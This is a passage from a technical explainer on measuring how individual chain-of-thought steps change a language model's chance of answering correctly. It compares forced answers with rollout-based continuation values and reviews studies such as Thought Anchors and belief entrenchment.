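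The alternative is to let the model continue reasoning from each cut, in fresh continuations called rollouts. If R rollouts start after every step and each is as long as the rest of the original trace, the model generates about

R × s × N(N − 1) / 2

tokens. With 50 rollouts per step in the same example, that is 50 × 40 × 1,225, or 2.45 million, roughly a thousand times the cost of forced answers. Rollouts are also slower per token, because generating text takes longer than scoring it.

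In practice, the saving depends on how long the traces are and how many answers are scored. When Royer and colleagues compared labeling methods, their own method processed 110 million tokens, even though it scored several correct and incorrect answers at each step. Math-Shepherd, which runs rollouts from every step, processed 4.8 billion, about 44 times as many. OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it uses a binary search to find the first wrong step, processed 820 million.

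Forced answers take little enough computing for small research groups to use them. Yu and colleagues used one A100 graphics processor, and each set of 900 to 2,000 questions took between 20 minutes and about four hours, including the time to generate the reasoning and run every method they compared. Their traces were short, however. For very long traces, token counts understate the computing and memory needed, because processing each answer token uses the whole stored prefix, which also takes up memory.

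### The access required

The full procedure requires the raw trace, a way to insert an answer prompt after a cut, and the probability of an answer the model might not choose. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, provide all three, but commercial interfaces in late 2026 generally do not.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among other models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary, but the full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so cutting up the summary would not show what the original steps did. It is also hard to insert an answer prompt, because Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a reply that the user has already begun,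 according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a company that makes software for AI agents.

OpenAI lists a generated summary among the settings for its reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." But according to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models can return output token probabilities when the user turns reasoning off. A researcher could then paste in part of a trace from an open-weight model and ask for a single letter. This would measure how GPT-5.2 uses another model's reasoning, not its own.

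Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of its developer documentation, says that Gemini returns only its final output by default, and summaries of its thoughts on request. Access to probabilities has been unreliable. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that log probabilities worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until that day, when the interface began rejecting requests for them. A reply adds that they had just stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user reports still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models. These are individual users' reports, but they show that a study relying on a commercial interface could lose its measurements partway through.

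Because of these restrictions, most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. The four studies in the table of prompts used versions of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Scalena and colleagues found that the point at which the answer settled depended mainly on the model family, so these results may not apply to closed models.

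## Answering now or reasoning on: two different probabilities

"The probability of the correct answer after this step" can mean two things. The forced-answer probability, F, is the model's chance of being right if it must answer immediately. The *continuation value*, V, is its chance of being right if it keeps reasoning from that point and answers when it has finished:

V(i) = P(final answer is y\* | question, steps 1 to i, reasoning continues)

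Unlike F, V depends on everything the model might write next, so a researcher has to estimate it from rollouts:

1. Keep the question and the trace up to the end of step i.
2. Let the model continue from there R times, with the same sampling settings that produced the trace.
3. Check each final answer against the reference answer.
4. Divide the number of correct answers by R.

If 60 of 100 rollouts end correctly, the estimate of V is 0.60. Its standard error with R rollouts is √(V(1−V)/R), which for V near 0.5 is about 0.05 with 100 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 rollouts per step, so it counts V as confidently above 0.5 only when the estimate reaches 0.64. Bachmann and colleagues, who call V the "potential" of a partial trace, use 128. They also subtract the length of the prefix from the token limit, because otherwise rollouts that start late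 in the trace would allow more total reasoning, which alone could raise V.

An estimate of V can be exactly zero, which has no logarithm. This is one reason to plot V as a plain probability.

### How one step can move F and V differently

The table gives a typical step for each combination.

| | V rises | V stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **F rises** | A calculation the model often gets wrong, done correctly this time | A routine calculation the model always does correctly |
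| **F stays about the same** | A good plan, before the model has carried out any of it | A restatement of the question |

In the invented readings for the Huhulian question, the sentence that multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 raises F from 0.33 to 0.97. But if the model almost always does this multiplication correctly, V would have been close to 1 from the start, and the sentence would barely change it.

V can stay flat during a step even if the model needs that step. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may do reliably but still need to do. V stays flat because the model was going to do the multiplication anyway.

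A plan has the opposite pattern. Suppose a model usually tries a method that fails on a problem, but this time it writes "Let me try induction instead", and induction works. Its chance of eventually reaching the correct answer has gone up a lot. But if it had to answer right after that sentence, it would be no more likely to be correct than before.

The two probabilities are equal at the end of the trace, because no reasoning remains. At the start, V(0) is the model's accuracy with reasoning and F(0) is its accuracy without it, so their difference is the benefit of reasoning. On the algebra word problems that Lanham and colleagues used, this benefit is about 0.15 (0.43 with reasoning and 0.28 without).

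The initial gap between F and V therefore depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's immediate answers to forecasting questions with its answers after free reasoning. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time. For questions like these, F(0) may be a fair guide to V(0). The two probabilities can still differ when the top answer is the same, because reasoning made the model more certain of its leading candidate on about two-thirds of the questions.

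### Why V does not rise on average

To continue from a prefix, the model must first write some next step, s. Its chance of success is therefore the average of its chances after each possible step, weighted by how likely it is to write that step:

V(i−1) = Σₛ P(s | prefix i−1) × V(prefix i−1 followed by s)

So V before a step equals the average of V after it, taken over all the steps the model might write. Individual steps can raise or lower V, but the average change is zero. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes a martingale as a model of a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

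For example, suppose V is 0.5 and the model is about to choose between two methods with equal probability. One would raise V to 0.9 and the other would lower it to 0.1. The average V after the choice is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as before the choice.

The average of ln V, however, falls from ln 0.5, or −0.69, to −1.20, because moving to 0.9 gains 0.59 and moving to 0.1 loses 1.61. This happens whenever a step can change V, because a fall in V lowers ln V by more than a rise of the same size increases it. A negative average step gain in ln V is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning is harmful. In log-odds the two moves cancel, at +2.20 and −2.20, but only because V started at 0.5.

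For the same reason, a routine calculation doesn't change V. If the model is certain to write a particular step, the average has only one term, so V after the step must equal V before it.

*TPPO* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, gives a formula for what an individual step does:

V(i) / (1 − V(i)) = Λ × V(i−1) / (1 − V(i−1))

Λ is the probability of the step among continuations that end correctly, divided by its probability among those that end incorrectly. In the example, the good method appears in 90% of the continuations that end correctly and 10% of those that end incorrectly. Λ is therefore 9, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 and V from 0.5 to 0.9. A step that is equally common in both groups has a Λ of 1 and leaves V unchanged. The logarithm of Λ is the weight of evidence introduced earlier. The concept applies exactly to V, because each step is evidence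 about whether the run will succeed, but only loosely to F.

The total movement in V is also limited. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, prove that the expected sum of squared changes in V over a whole trace is V(0) × (1 − V(0)), which is never more than 0.25. In the example, the choice of method contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and the rest of the trace, starting from either 0.9 or 0.1, contributes another 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Since the square of 0.25 is 0.0625, a trace of any length can contain at most four changes that large on average. The same formula applies from any point onward, so the expected sum of the remaining squared changes is small once V is close to 0 or 1.

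All of this assumes that the model continues its own trace under the same sampling settings. If a stronger model wrote the text, V can rise on average from one step to the next. When Bachmann and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of larger models' traces, as little as the first 20% of a trace noticeably improved its accuracy on competition problems. V can also drift if the researcher edits the trace or uses different sampling temperatures for the trace and the rollouts.

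### Averages over selected traces

Researchers often average curves only over traces that end in the correct answer. This makes the average V rise, even though it doesn't rise over all traces.

Suppose the model in the example attempts the problem 100 times:

| V after choosing a method | Attempts | End correctly | End incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

After the choice, V was 0.9 in 45 of the 50 correct traces and 0.1 in the other 5, so their average V rose from 0.5 before the choice to 0.82 after it. The average for the incorrect traces fell to 0.18, and the average over all traces stayed at 0.5. The average over correct traces looks like steady progress, even though the model in effect chose its method by tossing a coin.

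In general, the average of V after a step, among traces that end correctly, is

V + Var / V

where V is the value before the step and Var is the variance of the value after it. In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.82. A variance can't be negative, so the average over correct traces never falls.

Bachmann and colleagues prove the same result and take it as a sign that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. They also expected the result to make the curves of correct traces rise smoothly, and they describe the erratic curves they found as going against it. But the result concerns only the average. In the example, one in ten of the correct traces drops to 0.1 and then recovers, which is consistent with the proof. The good method did help the traces that used it, but a rising average over correct traces can't show that the model's steps tend to help.

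Including incorrect traces in the proportion the model produces them corrects this. The average of V should then be flat, apart from sampling error, and a clear slope would suggest a problem such as mismatched sampling settings. Taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces works only if the model is right half the time.

Selection can also make performance appear to decline. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examines whether models lose correct answers by thinking for too long. When the researchers scored each chain by its own final answer, accuracy among chains still running fell by 20 to 24 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But chains that reach an answer sooner drop out of the group, so the two averages cover different chains. When the researchers instead followed the same chains using forced answers, they found no decline within chains, and the drop came from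 the change in which chains were included. The first analysis also had to use forced answers for chains that hit the length limit, because those chains never gave a final answer. The comparison within chains is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which chains remain.

### Do beliefs stated along the way behave like V?

F has no corresponding law. A model forced to answer before a calculation may have to guess, but afterward it can report the result. F therefore rises predictably, even though the model was certain to do the calculation. On the algebra word problems, F must rise by an average of 0.15 over all the traces, correct and incorrect, while average V stays at 0.43.

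A perfectly rational reasoner's probability for a claim would be a martingale, like V. If the reasoner could predict that the next piece of evidence would on average make it more confident, it should be more confident already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test whether language models update their beliefs rationally.

He and colleagues used a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, instead of forced answers. The judge read the reasoning one step at a time and, after each step, estimated the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question was "yes". The scores therefore measure how convincing the text was to a reader, which could differ from the probability the reasoning model would have given. They chose this approach because models' own probabilities are often poorly calibrated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of one human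 evaluator and at 0.72 with those of another, on about 20 problems each.

For each combination of model, prompt and type of question, they fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before the change

The slope β₁ is the *Martingale Score*. For a rational reasoner it should be zero, because the current belief shouldn't predict the next change. A positive score means the reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

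They tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. The three exceptions all involved paper acceptance and a prompt to argue only for the model's existing view.

The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.103 means that a belief of 0.8 changes by about 0.05 more per step than a belief of 0.3. This difference is small for a single step but can add up over a long trace. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced the effect, and none of the 18 debate scores for forecasting differed significantly from zero.

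On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also tended to produce less accurate predictions. This correlation makes the score more credible as a sign of bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. It is unclear how far the results apply to reasoning models, because DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained to write long traces, and it showed the least entrenchment.

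Random errors push the slope in this kind of test below zero, because when one reading is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which interprets a negative slope as over-reaction, corrects for this by using the belief from one step earlier, which has a separate error. Such noise would have lowered the scores of He and colleagues, so it can't easily explain why nearly all of them were positive. The same regression on V estimated from a few dozen rollouts is likely to give a negative slope even if the true V is a perfect martingale.

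### Which sentences matter: the Thought Anchors experiment

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared forced answers and rollouts on the same traces and found that the two methods pick out different kinds of sentences.

The researchers used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and selected ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each problem, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 16% made plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking.

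In the forced-answer test, the researchers sampled 100 immediate answers after each sentence. They scored each sentence by how much the distribution of answers differed before and after it, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Unlike a step gain, KL divergence is never negative and doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a sentence can score highly by moving the model from one wrong answer to another.

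In the resampling test, the model continued reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence, writing something new in its place, and 100 times from just after it. The researchers discarded the continuations in which the new sentence meant nearly the same as the original, judging by the similarity of the two sentences' vector representations. They then measured the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the remaining continuations and in those that kept the original sentence. They call this divergence *counterfactual importance*.

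Discarding the similar sentences matters because the change in V can understate the importance of a sentence that the model almost always writes. Suppose the model writes a sentence 90% of the time, and V is 0.54 after that sentence and 0.14 after a different one. Before the sentence, V is 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.50. Writing the sentence therefore raises V by only 0.04, although replacing it with a different one would lower V by 0.40.

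On average, calculations affected forced answers most, but in the resampling test, planning and uncertainty sentences scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations the model would do. For example, once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the arithmetic follows in nearly every continuation.

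The problem they examine most closely is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The trace, whose sentences the researchers number from 0, goes as follows:

| Sentences | What the model writes |
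|---|---|
| 2–11 | Counts five digits, multiplies by four and concludes that the answer is 20 |
| 12 | Decides to check, by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
| 13 | Proposes calculating the number's value in decimal |
| 15–33 | Does the conversion and gets 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Finds that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 binary digits |
| 42–63 | Notices the conflict with 20 and repeats the calculation |
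| 64–73 | Works out that leading zeros explain the difference |

The share of rollouts ending in 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model reasoned towards 20, then rose sharply at sentence 13. That sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, although it contains no calculation and doesn't mention 19. Bogdan and colleagues report that forced answers don't reveal its role. This is expected, because a model stopped right after sentence 13 has only the argument for 20 to base its answer on.

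The researchers list five replacements that the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer, including "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". One of the three that led to a wrong answer was "Let me think. The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110." This replacement contains the fact that explains the correct answer, so a person reading the trace might well have judged it the more promising of the two.

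The experiment shows clearly that F and V can disagree about a sentence, but it is weaker evidence about which kinds of sentences matter in general. It covers ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model's success on them varied. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results, but on the same ten problems. Only the resampling test discards replacement sentences similar to the original, so the two tests differ in more than whether the model may continue reasoning. Resampling a calculation seldom produces a different sentence, so scores for calculations may be based on few continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten continuations.

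They also used the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to look for important sentences. Some parts of the model consistently gave more attention to planning, uncertainty and checking sentences, and little to calculations. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have more influence on later sentences in the resampling data, but the average correlation was only 0.22. This supports the general pattern but doesn't confirm the ranking of individual sentences.

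Even resampling can understate a sentence's importance. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), notes that reasoning models often restate a removed idea later in the trace. If the model skips the decimal conversion at sentence 13 but proposes it at sentence 20, the final answer may be the same, and sentence 13 will look unimportant. The paper therefore also measures a sentence's effect by comparing the original with traces in which the sentence's content never appears.

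### Choosing between F and V

F is the right measure for questions about stopping, because it shows whether the model could already have answered correctly at a given point or still needed the remaining reasoning. V is the right measure for questions about how the run turned out, such as which decision led to success, whether a mistake did lasting damage, or whether the model was likely to recover from it.

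When rollouts take too much compute, F can serve as a rough guide to where V changes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests this on four models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The researchers estimated V with 16 rollouts at up to 128 points in each trace. Each method under test then selected the ten points it ranked as most important. The researchers drew straight lines between the values of V at those points and measured how far the result was from the full curve.

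In all eight combinations of model and question set, the best method was one that tracked changes in the model's belief about the answer. However, the paper tests several such methods, and only one relies purely on forced answers. The others use the model's internal activations. The belief-based methods' advantage was sometimes small. On the science questions, their average error was between 5.94 and 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5, which read the trace and rated each step. On the mathematics questions, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the forced-answer method.

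The estimates of V in this test are noisy. In one of the paper's traces, V appears to change by at least 0.25 at eight points, twice the most that Yang and colleagues' result allows on average. A single trace can exceed that average, and chance would also produce some of these changes. When the true V stays at 0.5, two neighbouring estimates from 16 rollouts each will differ by 0.25 or more about a fifth of the time.

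A sensible compromise is to read F after every sentence and estimate V at about ten evenly spaced points. Wherever V differs clearly between two neighbouring points, the researcher can add more points between them to find the step that caused the change. Running rollouts only where F jumps would take less compute, but it would miss cases like sentence 13 in the hexadecimal trace.

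## Reading rises, drops and late jumps

Bachmann and colleagues plotted V for individual solutions and annotated the places where it changed. One example is a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is one of Alice's numbers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers.

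A number a is the largest element of 2ᵃ⁻¹ sets, because each smaller number can be in or out. The powers of two for Alice's numbers must therefore add up to 2,024. The only combination of different powers that does this is 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 2⁷ + 2⁶ + 2⁵ + 2³. So Alice's numbers are 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, which add up to 55.

| What Qwen2.5-7B writes | What V does |
|---|---|
| The equation in which the powers of two add up to 2,024 | Stays flat |
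| The idea that the binary form of 2,024 gives the exponents | Rises sharply |
| "Thus, the corresponding", followed by Alice's numbers | Jumps again at "corresponding" |

### Flat stretches

The solution depends on the equation in the flat stretch, but V stays flat there because the model usually finds that equation anyway. A curve can also stay flat near 0 because the model is making no progress, or near 1 because V has almost no room to rise, as often happens once the answer has settled.

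A flat curve for the correct answer can also occur while the probabilities of the wrong answers change. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks the share of rollouts that end in each possible answer. In one of its examples, 12 is the leading answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. If the correct answer were a third number, its curve could stay near zero during the switch. An entropy curve may not show the switch either, because traces for the same question could have similar entropy curves but different leading answers.

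### Sharp rises

Strictly speaking, the rise at the binary step shows only that this model often fails to take that step. In this case, it is also reasonable to interpret the rise as the moment the model found the key idea.

For the same reason, V can rise at a step that a person would find trivial. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word "corresponding" leads the model to list Alice's numbers right away. They found that without the word, the model continued with unnecessary calculations and got some of the numbers wrong. The jump therefore marks a point where the model could easily have gone wrong.

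Another of their examples is about Aya, who walks 9 km and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. The outing takes 4 hours at s km/h, and 2 hours and 24 minutes at s + 2 km/h. The task is to find how long it takes at s + ½ km/h. V rises only slightly while a Qwen2.5 model sets up the two equations and solves them to get s = 2.5. Most of the rise comes afterwards, when the model uses s to find t and adds t to the walking time. A person would probably find the algebra harder, but the curve shows that this model does the algebra reliably and often makes mistakes in the later steps.

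Words such as "wait" also tend to appear near rises, though they may not cause them. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, plotted F for reasoning models and found that it often rose in one jump rather than gradually. They then checked whether a large rise followed each "wait" before the jump. This happened about four times as often in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as in s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 reasoning traces.

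But models also write "wait" when they are stuck. At the start of a paragraph, the DeepSeek model gave the word an average probability of 26% in traces that ended incorrectly and 15% in those that ended correctly. If a model keeps writing "wait" until something works, a "wait" will always appear shortly before the rise. In a partial test of whether such words affect accuracy, Hwang and colleagues prevented models from writing the words most associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek model but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1-32B. Such words may therefore help some models, but the test blocked several words at once, so it can't show what any particular "wait" did.

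On an F curve, a sharp rise has a simpler possible cause: the text may just have stated the answer.

### Drops

In a third example from Bachmann and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B works on an optimisation problem about a radius that depends on the sides of a box. V climbs while the model sets up the problem, then falls sharply when it brings in the AM-GM inequality, which relates the average of several numbers to their product. V falls even though the inequality is true, because many continuations would follow it to a dead end. The inequality gives a lower bound that the real minimum doesn't reach, so it can't solve the problem. V recovers when the model stops using that result, finds that two of the sides must be equal, and solves a cubic equation.

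A drop in F can be even more misleading. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek-R1 model could already answer a mathematics problem correctly and inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer right after that sentence, the model was correct only 32% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 64% of the time. When allowed to continue reasoning, it was correct 94% of the time, almost the same as without the inserted sentence. The insertion therefore lowered F sharply but barely changed V. F could well dip in a similar way when a model considers a wrong answer in its own reasoning.

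If F falls and doesn't recover, the model may seem to have found the answer and then lost it by thinking too long. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, argue that this is common. They made five models that work with images and text answer after every line of reasoning. Stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average.

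*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found a much smaller effect in text-only mathematics. The researchers took 379 traces in which the model had reached a correct answer and restarted each four times from the first checkpoint where the answer was correct. Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 of the 379 traces. Most of the losses came from a few problems.

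Part of the difference may come from how often each study checked the answer. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every line, so each trace had many chances to be right by luck. The other study checked only once every 512 tokens. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple choice, yet a larger share of traces lost a correct answer on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is reasonable, but free-form questions may also be harder, in which case more of their traces would end incorrectly anyway. The studies also used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. For a single trace, restarting from the point where the answer was correct is a better test than the drop itself, because it shows whether the model tends to lose the answer or did so only once.

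### Steady climbs

A steady climb suggests that every step helped, but it can also occur when the model favored the correct answer from the start and its reasoning reinforced that preference, as in the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured.

Bachmann and colleagues searched for traces in which V climbs steadily. At each point, the model wrote several continuations of a fixed length. The researchers estimated V after each one, kept the one with the highest V, and repeated the process until the trace contained an answer. V rose almost throughout the resulting traces, and the solutions were shorter and clearer than usual.

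The search shows that a model can write traces in which nearly every part helps. It doesn't show that the model could find them by itself, because the improvement came from choosing the best candidate each time, which requires knowing the correct answer. The researchers also warn that, with enough candidates, the search could select a lucky guess, since stating the answer raises V faster than anything else.

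### How common each shape is

For their statistics, Bachmann and colleagues generated 128 traces from each of six models for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They discarded traces that ended incorrectly and problems that a model always solved. They then divided each remaining trace into 20 chunks and estimated V with 128 rollouts per reading. Their definitions are:

- **Sharp rise** (an "insight"): V rises by at least 40 percentage points from one reading to the next, not counting the last two steps.
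- **Sharp drop** (a "tangent"): V falls by at least 30 points, over one or more steps.
- **Late spike** (a "guess"): V is below 5% at the second-to-last reading.
- **Monotone**: V never falls by more than 10 points from one reading to the next.

The table gives the share of correct traces that meet each definition.

| Model | Reasoning model | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
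| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Many traces have at least one sharp rise, which supports the conclusion that the difficulty is often concentrated in a few steps. But an "insight" is defined only by the size of the rise, so it could be an idea like the binary step or a word like "corresponding".

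The figures for monotone curves are probably too low. If the true V stayed at 0.5 for a whole trace, sampling error alone would make the curve fail the test more than half the time. Sampling error is smaller when V is near 0 or 1.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that sharp drops are more common in reasoning models and connect this to overthinking. Their AIME results don't clearly support this. Llama-3.1-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, had sharp drops in 40% of its traces, compared with 18% for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The results on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, fit the claim better: the rates were 40% and 35% for the two reasoning models and 11% to 23% for the other four. However, both reasoning models are from the Qwen3 family, so the difference could come from something else about that family. And since the researchers kept only correct traces, the model recovered from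 every drop they counted, so the table can't show how often a model loses a correct answer by overthinking.

Drops in individual traces don't conflict with their theorem that V, averaged over correct traces, never falls. In fact, drops should be fairly common. Suppose 100 attempts start at V = 0.5, and V moves in small steps until it reaches 0 or 1:

1. An attempt can't reach 0 without passing 0.2, so every attempt that stays above 0.2 ends correctly.
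2. Over all the attempts, V must still average 0.5. This requires 62.5 of them to fall to 0.2 at some point, because 62.5 × 0.2 + 37.5 × 1 = 50.
3. A fifth of those 62.5 attempts, or 12.5, recover and end correctly.
4. In total, 50 attempts end correctly, so a quarter of the correct traces contain a drop of at least 30 points.

The 5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore surprisingly low. Its V may have jumped over the middle range, or some drops may have occurred between readings.

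A model's averages are a poor guide to its individual traces. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared sixteen models on four sets of questions, using seven measures of a curve's shape, such as how often the leading answer changed. On every measure, traces from the same model on the same set of questions varied more than the models' averages did. Some of that variation is sampling error, since they used only 16 rollouts per reading. They also sorted traces by whether the correct answer led at the start, middle and end, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* sorts V curves into six patterns.

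### Late jumps and guesses

In one trace from Qwen3-0.6B, V stays low through almost the entire solution and jumps only when the model gives its final answer, 80. Bachmann and colleagues point out that 80 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and that the model wrote this in its own solution. This is strong evidence that the model guessed, but it comes from the text as well as the curve.

The curve alone shows only that success was unlikely. Of all the traces that reach a point where V is 5%, one in 20 goes on to the correct answer. That trace may have guessed, or it may have correctly done a final calculation that the model nearly always gets wrong. The length of the last chunk also matters, because a short chunk leaves little room for work. With 20 chunks, the last one is 30 tokens in a 600-token solution, but 1,000 tokens in a 20,000-token trace, which is enough for a derivation.

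A late jump in F is even weaker evidence of guessing. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes solutions that follow a single line of reasoning, in which the probability of the correct answer is concentrated at the very end. The Huhulian solution is one example. Measuring V just before the jump helps distinguish ordinary reasoning like this, where V is usually already high, from a lucky guess.

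Guesses can greatly inflate pass@k, a common measure of ability that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a 72% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts. Bachmann and colleagues used late spikes to identify guesses and recalculated pass@k for two Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025. They found that the original scores were heavily inflated.

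The correction is approximate. It penalises traces in which the hardest step comes last, and it misses guesses that a model makes earlier and then justifies over several paragraphs. The threshold also has to suit the question format. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so the researchers raised the threshold from 5% to 25%. They found late spikes in 19% of traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 18% from Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH-500, with the original threshold, the rate was below 2% for all six models.

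### Giving one model's reasoning to another

If a sharp rise reflects a useful idea, the same text might also help a different model. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the 1989 AIME, which asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The problem is easy for anyone who knows the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². With n = 28, the square root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

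Qwen3-0.6B became more accurate when given partial traces from Qwen3-32B or from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer, though it benefited more from Qwen3-32B's traces. The researchers also gave two Qwen2.5 models parts of the clean solutions that the much larger Qwen3-235B writes after it has finished reasoning. In each case, the weaker model's accuracy rose as it received more text, and it solved problems it had previously failed.

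The researchers take this as evidence that useful ideas carry over between models. But some of the text may have given the answer away, since long traces often state a candidate answer early and then check it. Forcing the weaker model to answer right after the borrowed text would help separate the two explanations. If it already answers correctly, it may just be copying, but if it needs further reasoning to get there, the text more likely gave it a useful start.

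### Average curves for right and wrong traces

An average over many traces can have a shape that none of them has. Suppose each of ten traces jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the first in the first tenth of its length, the second in the second tenth, and so on. The average climbs by 0.08 in each tenth, although every trace is flat except for one jump.

*Think or Not?* plots averages of this kind for QwQ-32B. The researchers measured F and the entropy over the candidate answers after each paragraph, rescaled the traces to the same length, and fitted separate curves for correct and incorrect ones. In the correct traces, F rose and entropy fell. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results.

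We should expect a gap between the two F curves at the end, because a model will give the correct answer a high probability if it has just finished reasoning toward it, but not if it has reasoned toward another answer. We can learn something new only from the parts of the curves before that point.

Even before any reasoning, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability in traces that ended correctly than in those that didn't, especially on MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The paper calls this an initial intuition. But this starting probability, F(0), depends only on the question, so it is the same for every trace of that question. The gap must therefore come from differences between questions. The model tends to end up right on questions where it gives the correct answer a higher probability at the start.

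The curves also differed between tasks:

- On CommonsenseQA, entropy fell quickly at the start. Telling the model to skip careful thinking even led to a higher final F than full reasoning, although accuracy was about the same (85.0% vs. 85.3%).
- On MMLU-Pro and on MuSR, which asks about long stories such as murder mysteries, the curves for correct and incorrect traces separated gradually.
- On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, entropy rose before it fell.

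The paper suggests that early reasoning on ProntoQA makes the model consider more possibilities and reduces its overconfidence. But entropy would also rise if the model were simply switching from one answer to the other. For example, if the probability of "true" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 as the probability passes through 0.5, then returns to 0.50. Plotting the probability of each answer would show which of these happened.

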